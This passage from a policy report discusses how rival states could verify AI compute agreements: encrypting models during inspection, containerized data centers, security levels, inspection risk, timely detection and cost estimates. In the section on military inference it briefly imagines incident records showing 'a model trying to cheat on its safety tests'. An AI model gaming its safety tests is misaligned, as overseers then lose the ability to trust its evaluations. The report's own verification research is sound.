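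The same idea can protect the whole building. Gateways would use keys from both states to decrypt everything that enters and encrypt everything that leaves, and neutral parties could add a third key. A stolen output file would then be unreadable without all the keys, as long as the encryption is not broken.

### A copy that a rival keeps for later

A spy who can't read an encrypted model today can store it and wait for better methods. Most systems encrypt a large file with a fast cipher such as AES, then use a public-key method to deliver the short AES key. The public-key method is the weaker point because large quantum computers could break older versions of it, so NIST has standardized replacements such as ML-KEM. These rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

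On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that it doesn't threaten the standards at present. The attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(c log n)

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and c is a constant. For very large n, this grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks. Against even its weakest version, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG nevertheless considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future.

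Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed switch could itself cause a leak. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. It also urged organizations to move away from older methods faster, starting with critical systems, and called for re-examining cryptographers' projections given the rapid progress of AI. Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*.

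The file cipher, AES, looks safer. In July, an Anthropic model improved the best known attack on a shortened version of it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it affects no system in use.

The danger to the two states depends on how long a secret stays valuable. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a rival could match a five-year-old model with about 1/180 of the original computation, so the stolen weights would have lost most of their value. Military data used in training could stay sensitive for decades, and so could questions about biological weapons. Signatures carry less of this risk because a forgery made ten years later can't change a verdict both sides have already accepted.

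CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken method. These measures protect future transfers, but nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a spy already has. The Verifier is the party most likely to collect the Prover's files, and because it knows its own key, only the Prover's layer of the double encryption protects the files from it. The Prover should therefore make that layer a hybrid.

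Carrying the model on physical drives is a stronger option. The Prover can fill one drive with two terabytes of random numbers, combine them bit by bit with the model, and put the result on a second drive. A thief who copies only one drive learns nothing about the model, however powerful their computer is. If the drives travel separately and both sides watch them being destroyed after the check, a thief would have to copy both in transit to get the model.

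### Data centers in shipping containers

Armed forces may be unwilling to show inspectors where their AI chips are, since an enemy could then target the chips. For such cases, Harack and colleagues propose a containerized data center, a shipping container that holds one or more pods. They call the idea highly speculative.

Both states would first inspect the container in a shared facility, because if they took turns in their own laboratories, each would suspect the other of altering the hardware. They would then seal the container and switch on its monitoring, and the Prover could move it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence of what its chips are doing and evidence that nobody has opened it. This evidence would travel through a network that the Prover runs to disguise the container's location. If contact broke off for longer than an agreed time, the Prover would have to bring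 the container back for inspection.

The evidence could still reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues describe a Verifier that sets off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and checks when it appears in the sensor data. Seismic waves travel at roughly 6 kilometers per second, so a reading accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about 600 meters. Three such events could locate the container. Readings accurate only to the minute would leave an uncertainty of 360 kilometers, but they would make brief tampering harder to spot. Shielding would help hide the location, as would sending the readings only to inspection programs that the Prover has examined.

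Repairs are also a problem. For example, if a container holds four racks of 72 chips each and 5 percent of chips fail each year, about 14 will need replacing annually. The Prover would have to install spares in advance, accept a gradual loss of performance, or keep returning the container to the shared facility.

The most serious weakness is that the Prover holds the container for months with no foreign guard nearby. The physical attacks of 2025 required that kind of access to extract a chip's keys. Harack and colleagues would give the enclosure, the chips, the network switches and the sensors separate keys, so that the Prover would have to defeat several systems without setting off an alarm. That would make cheating harder, but the Verifier would still have to trust hardware it can no longer visit.

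Military containers may therefore suit only limited agreements. Harack and colleagues describe one that allows containers to run models but not train them, while all major training takes place in large data centers at known locations. If one state began to leave the agreement, the other could threaten its training sites but could not be sure of destroying its mobile chips, and this uncertainty would weaken the incentive to strike first. The arrangement makes sense only if both states believe that training new models could shift the balance of power between them and that running existing ones could not.

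## How much security is enough for states to accept inspection

A state that seals its military chips in a container, or sends a secret model to a neutral data center, still risks losing the secrets inside. No design removes that risk completely, so each government has to decide how much of it to accept. A cautious adviser to the Prover could make a simple case for accepting none:

1. Checking an AI computation puts the Prover's secrets within a rival's reach.
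2. The rival can mount top-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion.
3. Only a site at SL5 can withstand such operations.
4. No civilian AI site is at SL5.
5. States therefore can't let rivals inspect sensitive computations today.

The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that a state should refuse any inspection if a rival's best attack on the site would succeed.

### Testing the argument

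Inspections that provide assurance have long provided opportunities for espionage too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one case, the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

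How much a check exposes depends on what it examines. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns AI chips less sensitive than information about how they are used. A rival that learns where the chips are might make the building a military target, but it gains no model or algorithm. A network tap that sends out only hashes also reveals little if it works as designed. A secret test is riskier, because the weights must enter a machine that the Verifier's engineers helped set up.

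Daley warns that better AI tools will make it easier both to detect violations and to extract secrets from the same data. Power readings that look harmless when the states sign an agreement might reveal a model's design five years later, and the Prover can't take them back.

The rival could almost certainly mount top-priority operations, but RAND expects even the most capable states to save them for a handful of targets. An agreement might cover 50 halls, so most of them would face less ambitious attacks. The rival also takes a risk as Verifier, because it may lose access to every site if the Prover finds a transmitter in the Verifier's equipment. That risk is least likely to deter theft of the best military models, which could be worth more to the rival than the agreement.

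SL5 might not stop a top-priority operation, since RAND's experts disagreed widely about what would. If the pessimists are right that nothing would, waiting for SL5 won't make inspection safe. But governments already keep valuable secrets on computers that such an attack might breach, so they evidently don't insist on certainty elsewhere.

The best-supported claim is that no civilian site has reached SL5. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met even SL3 in mid-2025, and security reviews reported this December suggest that the leading American companies are still at or below SL3. However, the most sensitive computations may run in military data centers, whose protections are secret. The states could also run the checks in a neutral data center instead of securing every existing one.

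If a rival would spend $1 billion to steal a model, the model's owner can't yet count on keeping it safe during a check that requires access to the weights themselves. Similarly, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says that confidential computing in current chips already allows checks on low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive computations, it calls for serious investment in data center security and verification equipment.

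A more optimistic article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that for commercial models, confidential computing is probably good enough to start with, and that the pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could be applied at scale now. That seems reasonable for a company and a friendly government, but less so for rivals, given the cheap physical attacks of 2025.

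### The risk that inspection adds

A state considering inspection should ask how much the inspection adds to the risk that a rival steals its model, since the rival may be able to steal it anyway. Baker and colleagues make this point about a computing cluster that both sides guard. They concede that somebody might bribe the staff, but argue that the Prover already accepts such risks when it keeps secrets in its own data centers.

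Let p be the chance that the rival steals the model without any inspection, and q the chance that the inspection opens a separate route that works. If the two are independent, the model stays safe only if both routes fail, so the total chance of theft is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting p leaves the added exposure:

q(1 − p)

Suppose q is 5 percent. At a weakly guarded hall where p is 60 percent, inspection raises the chance of theft to 62 percent. At a well-guarded hall where p is 2 percent, inspection raises it to 6.9 percent, more than three times as high. These figures are invented, but whatever the values, the same inspection adds more risk at a better-guarded hall, where the secrets are usually worth more too.

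Better security may not make inspection acceptable by itself, because the inspection's share of the total risk rises from about 3 percent in the weakly guarded hall to about 70 percent in the well-guarded one. If American companies reach SL5 while the Verifier's devices stay as they are, those devices may become the easiest way in. The monitoring equipment therefore has to improve along with the halls.

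Inspection can also make theft harder. Shielded racks, sealed servers and a full list of every cable would hinder other spies as well as a cheating Prover. If these measures cut the weakly guarded hall's original risk from 60 to 30 percent, the total with inspection would be

1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335

or about 34 percent, far below the risk before the agreement. A company with poor security might therefore gain from being inspected, even by a rival's experts.

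### Why governments may still judge by the worst case

A government could accept this arithmetic and still refuse inspection. Nobody can measure p or q with much confidence, because successful spies try to leave no trace. If spies stole secrets through equipment that a leader had agreed to install, the leader would also have to defend that decision, which would not be true of an ordinary hack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that accusations of AI theft already complicate the US–China talks.

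A better reason to look beyond averages is that using the same simple device everywhere makes inspection easier but raises the risk of losing every model at once. Suppose the Verifier installs taps in 20 halls, each with a 5 percent chance of a flaw that lets it steal a model. If the flaws are independent, the Prover should expect to lose one model and will almost certainly not lose all 20. If every tap has the same design, and therefore the same flaws, the expected loss is still one model, but the chance of losing all 20 is 5 percent.

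As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover keep the devices off the internet, so that the Verifier can't easily send a command to many of them at once. The states could also use two or three designs, but they would have to examine each one.

Refusing inspection also has a worst case, in which the rival secretly trains a much stronger model while the Prover stays within the limit. Daley describes the numbers of inspections proposed in 1963 as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and the same will be true of AI. A state that fears a rival's secret progress more than theft may accept inspection with security well below SL5. But if a state expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to accept inspection at any security level because, as Daley notes, warning its rival would weaken that lead.

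### Catching a violation in time

The Verifier doesn't need certainty either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a standard called timely detection, under which inspectors should notice that a significant amount of nuclear material is missing before a state could turn it into a bomb. They have traditionally checked separated plutonium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year, because turning the uranium into a weapon takes much longer.

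For AI, a check is timely if

time to detect + time to respond < time to a decisive gain

The Prover's 10,000-chip hall performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. After the declared run, the Prover would need another 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the limit, or about 188 days of secret training. Suppose the Verifier samples the records once a month, takes another month to re-run the sample, and the governments then argue for two months. They would respond within four months, at least two months before the Prover could reach the limit. With 100,000 chips, the Prover would reach the limit in 19 days, and a four-month response would come more than three months too late.

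Reaching the limit doesn't yet give the Prover a decisive advantage, because the Prover still has to train well past the limit, test the model and put it to use. Nobody knows how long that would take, but it could be quick if the model speeds up further AI research.

The need for timely detection also limits how long the Prover can delay a check to let its secrets age. In the smaller hall, the Prover could ask for a delay of about two months. In the larger hall, it couldn't ask for any, and the two sides would have to shorten their existing process.

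The time available also shrinks as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the pace of 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 188 days to train today would take about 94 days on the same chips eight months from now. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed amount of computation. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

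Agreeing on the response in advance would save time. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, and partial penalties. They also point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. With a similar rule for AI, the Prover couldn't gain months by disputing inspectors' access.

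### Six layers of evidence

The Verifier can also avoid depending on any single device. Baker and colleagues divide its work into four tasks. It has to confirm that

- the Prover really did the work it declared;
- that work follows the rules;
- the declared data centers did no other large jobs;
- there are no large undeclared clusters of AI chips.

They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle complete all four tasks.

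| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Untrusted suppliers, flaws that may require new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar readings, compared with re-run work | Wide margins of error, unsolved technical problems |
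| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

If the layers are independent, each can be fairly weak. Six layers that each have a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation would together detect it with a probability of

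1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent, the same as a single very good layer. An inspection regime could therefore tolerate chips with some flaws and seals that a skilled technician can sometimes defeat.

Additional layers raise the chance of catching a violation only if they can detect that violation. If six layers monitor the declared halls but only two can detect a hidden hall, each with a 40 percent chance, the Prover will build a hidden hall and face a 64 percent chance of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a regime by its weakest task. They add that a Prover could combine small violations, such as some unreported work in a declared hall and a few chips elsewhere. One solution is to set the threshold for each type of violation at half the overall limit.

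The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors may both need trusted machines to analyze their data, so a rigged machine could defeat both layers. Hiring a small, loyal team weakens all three personnel layers.

The personnel layers make the technical ones harder to defeat, since somebody has to find the flaws and alter the chips. Developers publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centers. If a violation needed 50 accomplices and each had a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure would be about 64 percent. With five accomplices, it would be about 10 percent. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people AI development needs, which would weaken this protection over time.

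Each extra layer of verification raises the risk that the Prover's secrets will leak. If each of six layers had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking an important secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent. National intelligence adds little to the risk because states spy on one another even without an agreement. Interviews and whistleblower reports, if limited to agreed questions, add less risk than a device would. Two states might therefore start with these three layers, which need little new technology, and add devices as they learn to trust them.

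### Four checks and the security they need

The four checks below differ more in how much harm a leak would do than in how hard it is to cheat. The levels in the last column are inferred from the attackers each secret would probably attract. No treaty has adopted them.

| Check | Secrets at risk | Integrity needed | What published work supports | Inferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at a declared site | Location, number and type of chips | Registry entries, marks and seals that the Prover can't fake | Less sensitive than checking how chips are used | SL3 |
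| Compute limit on a commercial training run | Weights, training code and data | Complete records of the hall's work, checked before the Prover can gain from a violation | Feasible within about five years of serious effort | SL4 for the hall, SL5 for the room that re-runs the work |
| Secret test of a commercial model | Weights and test questions | The right model, the agreed program and a true score | Possible now at a limited scale | SL3 between friendly states, SL4 with joint guards between rivals |
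| Military inference | Weights, requests, purpose and location | Nearly continuous records, checked within days | Needs major investment in security | SL5, confirmed by both sides |

Counting chips requires SL3 mainly because inspectors walk past machines that may hold a frontier model. At that level, staff search the premises for unauthorized devices, so an inspector would find it harder to hide a bug. Inspectors don't need network access, and the Prover can switch off or cover screens. Several companies may be close enough to SL3 for chip counts to begin soon.

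Checking a compute limit requires much more security than running a secret test, even for the same commercial model. The test exposes one model to one program for perhaps a few minutes, whereas checking the limit requires a year of records and re-runs of the actual training. SL4 is a plausible minimum for the hall because a frontier company's training methods would interest any leading intelligence agency. The room for the re-runs needs stronger security because it contains the Verifier's own machines.

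How much security the secret test needs depends mostly on whether the states are friends or rivals. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware (cited in Baker et al.). Friendly states can accept that risk, since they are unlikely to attack each other's machines. Rivals would need joint guards to keep either side from using a physical attack to read the test questions or the model weights.

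Military inference is the hardest case because a leak could reveal plans as well as a model, and because the violator might gain from a forbidden use within a day, long before anyone re-runs the work to check it. Scher and Thiergart note that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, and they want the other party to be able to verify that protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that military data centers might be completely air-gapped, with only minimal statements of compliance leaving them. If such a data center recorded nearly all its work, its owner could later use the records to support a claim about a particular incident, such as a model trying to cheat on its safety tests. That could make incident alerts between the United States and China more credible.

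The number of sites that need strong protection depends on how large a data center must be before it is monitored. Scher and Thiergart consider thresholds equivalent to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and conclude that nobody can settle this yet. Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, but think a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. A high threshold would leave only a few sites to secure, but a violator could do more computing without crossing it.

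### Stricter rules can need less security

A complete halt to AI training might be easier to inspect than a limit on it. Inspectors can confirm that a hall has no power without reading any code, and the owner can remove the weights before the inspection. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, states could switch the data centers back on.

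AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside the staff, with access to hardware and research projects, could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That may well be true, and if so, integrity alone doesn't require exotic devices. But inspectors who can examine research projects can also remember the methods, so the Prover would have to accept a great deal of exposure.

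As a middle option between a halt and a limit, states could allow only inference with approved models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into this option alone. Lui considers verifying training arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue. Under an inference-only rule, the Prover would not have to expose its training code, but the Verifier would still have to check the approved weights and account for the data hall's other work.

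### What experts and governments have said

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its abstract doesn't endorse a particular security level. According to the abstract, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, which might be easier to agree on than a security level.

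In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs would greatly reduce what a check exposes, but the Verifier would still need physical evidence about the other work done in the hall.

AI developers may be more willing than their governments to accept inspection. According to Amodo, which builds verification tools, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Supporting such tools is a much smaller step than letting a rival's inspectors into the data centers where models are trained.

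Governments have gone further on reporting than on inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that these reports don't replace external oversight. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could disrupt the US–China dialogue. The incident alerts under discussion don't require either government to enter the other's data centers, so they can agree on the alerts without specifying a level of security.

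## What it would cost and how long it would take

An incident alert channel costs little more than the salaries of the people who answer it. Inspecting data centers also takes shielding, monitoring devices, spare computing power and guards, and nobody seems to have published a total price. Prices exist for some of the parts, and they are easiest to judge when compared with the cost of the data center.

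### One gigawatt as a yardstick

The industry measures large AI data centers by the electrical power they can draw. The research group Epoch AI modeled a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment and estimated its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. This figure spreads the purchase price over the equipment's lifetime and adds running costs such as electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the owner replaces the computers after three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

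Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the upfront cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion. About $30 billion of this pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, land, power and cooling equipment.

There is no established figure for how much strong security adds. The percentages below are assumptions that only show the scale.

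| Assumed security premium | On the upfront cost of $44 billion | On the yearly cost of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $440 million | $85 million |
| 5% | $2.2 billion | $425 million |
| 10% | $4.4 billion | $850 million |

The two columns cover roughly the same money, so adding them would count it twice. A 10 percent premium, or $4.4 billion, would pay for a much tougher building, since it is almost a third of what the owner spends on everything except computers.

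Electricity makes up surprisingly little of the yearly cost. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. A year's electricity then costs

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or about 7 percent of the total. An idle site is therefore almost as expensive as a busy one. Even with the power off, it costs its owner about $22 million a day, so four days of downtime cost about as much as a 1 percent premium for a whole year. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time already complicates decisions about how to contain an intruder. It would also make owners reluctant to stop their machines for inspectors.

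### Pricing the parts

Shielding may be the cheapest part. MIRI estimates that the materials for its enclosures, jammers, filters and sensors would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack, $30 billion buys about 7,500 racks, so the materials for the gigawatt site would cost $33 million to $141 million. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make most power filters by hand, to order. The steel for one enclosure costs only a few hundred dollars.

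Securing the optical fibers could cost far more. A group of racks that only runs finished models needs a handful of the relays that stop hidden signals in the light, while a group that trains models needs hundreds. MIRI expects hundreds of relays to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. For the gigawatt site, 1 to 9 percent is $300 million to $2.7 billion. Network taps would add to this cost, but they have no published price because the best-developed design is still a software simulation.

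Taking apart ten racks for inspection may destroy $40 million worth of hardware. Even then, if the Prover has altered 1 percent of the racks, a random sample of ten has about a 90 percent chance of missing every altered one. MIRI suggests taking apart selected components instead, since some of the best hiding places are in parts that are cheap to replace.

Recomputing 1 percent of the site's work would take about 1 percent more computing, or $85 million a year, if the trusted machines were as efficient as the Prover's. If they needed ten times as much hardware and electricity, the cost would rise to $850 million. The Verifier may not need to recompute that much, however. Re-running 300 random one-minute segments every month would cover 3,600 of the year's 525,600 minutes, or 0.7 percent, and cost about $58 million a year on machines as efficient as the Prover's. Checking inference is far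 cheaper because, by Cankaya's calculation, it takes only a few server processors.

Slowing down the computation can easily cost more than building steel walls. Even at the 98 percent speed that NVIDIA advertises for confidential computing, the gigawatt site would lose $170 million worth of output a year. If it trained models all year with the 19 percent slowdown that Liu and Sharma measured, it would lose 16 percent of its output, worth about $1.4 billion.

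The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant, which is a rough guide to how many an AI site might need. Thirty inspectors would cost about $4 million a year at $130,000 each, the top of the pay range at the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies, or $15 million at the $500,000 that a senior AI engineer may earn. Guards, housing and travel would add to this, but no one has published an estimate for an AI site.

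Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers by 0.24 to get a yearly cost that covers replacement and the cost of capital. If the same factor applies to the monitoring equipment, the yearly costs for a gigawatt site that trains models are roughly as follows.

| Part | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding, jammers, filters and sensors | $8 million | $34 million |
| Relays on optical fibers | $72 million | $648 million |
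| Thirty inspectors | $4 million | $15 million |
| Taking apart ten racks once a year | $40 million | $40 million |
| Recomputing 1 percent of the work | $85 million | $85 million |
| Confidential computing at 98 percent speed | $170 million | $170 million |
| Total | $379 million | $992 million |

The total is between 4 and 12 percent of what the site would cost without verification. This excludes the hardened building, the taps, the research and any new chips. Several entries rest on a single early estimate. The Prover could save the $170 million by using network taps in its own halls and leaving confidential computing to the neutral data center.

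Even the high estimate looks small next to the cost of a shutdown, which David (in Somerville) expects a training pause to require today. A gigawatt site that stood idle for a year would cost its owner about $7.9 billion. Part of that loss would be unavoidable, since the treaty's purpose is to stop training. The rest would come from halting medical research, translation and other permitted work that could have continued with better tools.

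### An inspectorate larger than the IAEA's

The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear safeguards was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. A 1 percent security premium at two one-gigawatt sites would cost about as much. But the IAEA's budget covers inspectors, laboratories and equipment, not the fences and guards at nuclear plants, which the plants' owners pay for.

If an AI agreement covered 50 sites with 30 inspectors each, the inspectors' pay alone would be about $195 million a year at international bodies' rates and $750 million at the AI industry's. An AI inspectorate could therefore cost several times as much as nuclear safeguards. But if each site had a gigawatt of computing equipment, even the higher figure would be less than 0.2 percent of the sites' own costs. The obstacle is likely to be that a budget committee would compare the new agency's cost with the IAEA's instead of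 with the data centers'.

### Why retrofitting costs more

IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all. Before the equipment is installed, contractors can line the walls, floor and ceiling with metal and route all cables through a few openings. Once the data center is running, they have to do this work around racks worth billions of dollars, and someone must vet and watch every electrician who comes in.

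If a retrofit closed the whole gigawatt site for 30 days, the downtime would cost about $650 million, more than a 1 percent premium on the original construction would have cost. MIRI's defenses should be less disruptive because crews can install them one group of racks at a time. If each group is out of service for two days, the site loses the equivalent of two full days of operation, or about $43 million, however the crews schedule the work. But a training run that uses all the racks may have to stop whenever one group is out of service.

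The Verifier may also prefer new buildings because it can watch a hall being built and check that nobody lays a secret cable under the floor. In an existing hall, inspectors have to search for one, and they may never be sure they have looked everywhere.

IAPS reports that American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers. Every data hall they finish without security features will either need a retrofit later or stay less secure.

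### Three plans for better security

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US government program to develop SL5 protection over two to three years. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, staff, facilities and joint security operations. The aim is to have the tools ready if AI models become important enough to national security to warrant them, and companies would not have to use them all immediately.

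The sprint would start with a study of whether an SL5 data center is feasible and which existing buildings could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them from scratch. These sites would test individual components, train staff and provide emergency housing for a model found to need protection only after it was trained. Government-owned SL5 data centers would follow, at a cost of "tens of billions". Since a gigawatt of ordinary servers costs $44 billion, most of that money would probably go to computers and buildings that the country might have paid for anyway.

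Much of the sprint would also help a state prepare for inspection. For example, Nevo wants the government to release anti-tamper technology that it has so far kept from industry. But a Verifier would have to examine that technology before relying on it, and a government that hesitates to share it with American companies is unlikely to show it to China. Nevo also proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses. These exercises would test how well the Prover keeps its secrets but would not convince the Verifier that the Prover obeys the rules.

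IAPS recommends four less expensive steps:

- a security standard for AI data centers, which begins with current best practice and later covers state attackers;
- government funding for neglected research, such as protecting AI chips against side channels;
- a system for companies and governments to share information about attacks and near misses;
- a shift of key supply chains from China to more trusted countries.

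The first step has begun with NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson. For the second, IAPS suggests two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a tiny request by this industry's standards. The fourth step would probably cost the most. It would also fit poorly with a US–China agreement, which might require American data centers to accept some equipment that China had built or at least approved.

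The third plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, which had about 40 members in May 2025 and 100 in its technical group alone by March 2026. Its targets are readiness by 2028 or 2029 and activation within six months. The six-month target covers only the final step, after the company has finished the slow work on buildings, hardware and staff.

All three plans aim mainly to protect American AI from theft. Research on verification between states has had much less support. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described those working on the technology as "a small group of engineers". The nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted the *AViD* workshop in May, which drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). The event's material also carried the logo of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

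The planned European testbed will rely partly on public money, because a government-funded institute will attack the equipment. In the United States, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) called for federal research that would include AI hardware security. No public total exists for what governments and donors spend on verification hardware.

### Months for devices, years for chips

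The published timetables differ mainly because they cover different parts of the system.

| Part | Published estimate | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Several months of focused work, on the optimistic view | Attack tests, mass production, installation |
| Registry of newly made chips | Less than a year | Cooperation from manufacturers |
| Switching on SL5 at a prepared company | Up to six months | Unfinished work on buildings, chips or staff |
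| Nevo's sprint | Two to three years | Coordination among many agencies |
| SL5 readiness | 2028 or 2029 | Staff vetting, supply of suitable chips |
| Verified rules for data center computations | A few years, at most about five | Lack of political will |
| New security features in AI chips | Years of development, then years of replacement | Manufacturers' other priorities |

Much of this work can go on in parallel, so the slowest necessary part determines how long it takes. If, for illustration, new chips took three years to develop and the old ones stayed in use for five more, the last unprotected chips would go out of use after eight years. The new chips would do most of the computing much sooner if the industry kept growing quickly. States that want an agreement before then have to rely on devices outside the chip, which Harack and colleagues think require no speculative advances in technology.

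Data centers also take a long time to build. Brookings lists permits, environmental reviews, scarce components and a shortage of skilled construction workers among the causes of delay. Some American counties have stopped new data centers, and some states are considering doing the same. A security report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that Chinese generators and transformers will take increasingly long to arrive, because China will quietly divert them to its own data centers. An agreement between the US and China might ease that problem, but it could hardly depend on deliveries that either side can withhold.

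Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that the work to meet these targets needed to happen within one to two years and that the field was "probably about three years late". RAND proposes a faster route for one kind of building, the secure inference center, which it recommends for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Staffing may delay the schedule as much as hardware does. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and many of the industry's engineers are not US citizens. Thiergart also thinks strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much, and few top engineers want to move to a remote data center in the desert. There are no published estimates of what these problems would cost, but a company in a close race might worry about them more than about the cost of a stronger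 building.

### Does AI lower the bill?

AI has already made formal proofs, an expensive part of high security, much cheaper. Unlike tests, these proofs cover every possible case. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that specialists needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify its 8,700 lines of code. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day per line of code.

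At the same rate, verifying the 3,543 lines of hardware code in the research prototype that checks another processor's output would take about eight person-years. That is manageable for one device, but engineers would have to repeat part of the work after every change, and a verification system has many devices.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that the need for years of expert effort is no longer the obstacle it was.

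The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress somewhat, because the new proofs establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, whereas many of the new proofs show that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. A network tap whose code met that standard could still leave out traffic.

The Verifier could even accept a proof that the Prover's AI wrote, because a comparatively simple program can check it. That would leave both sides' engineers more time to agree on what the device must do.

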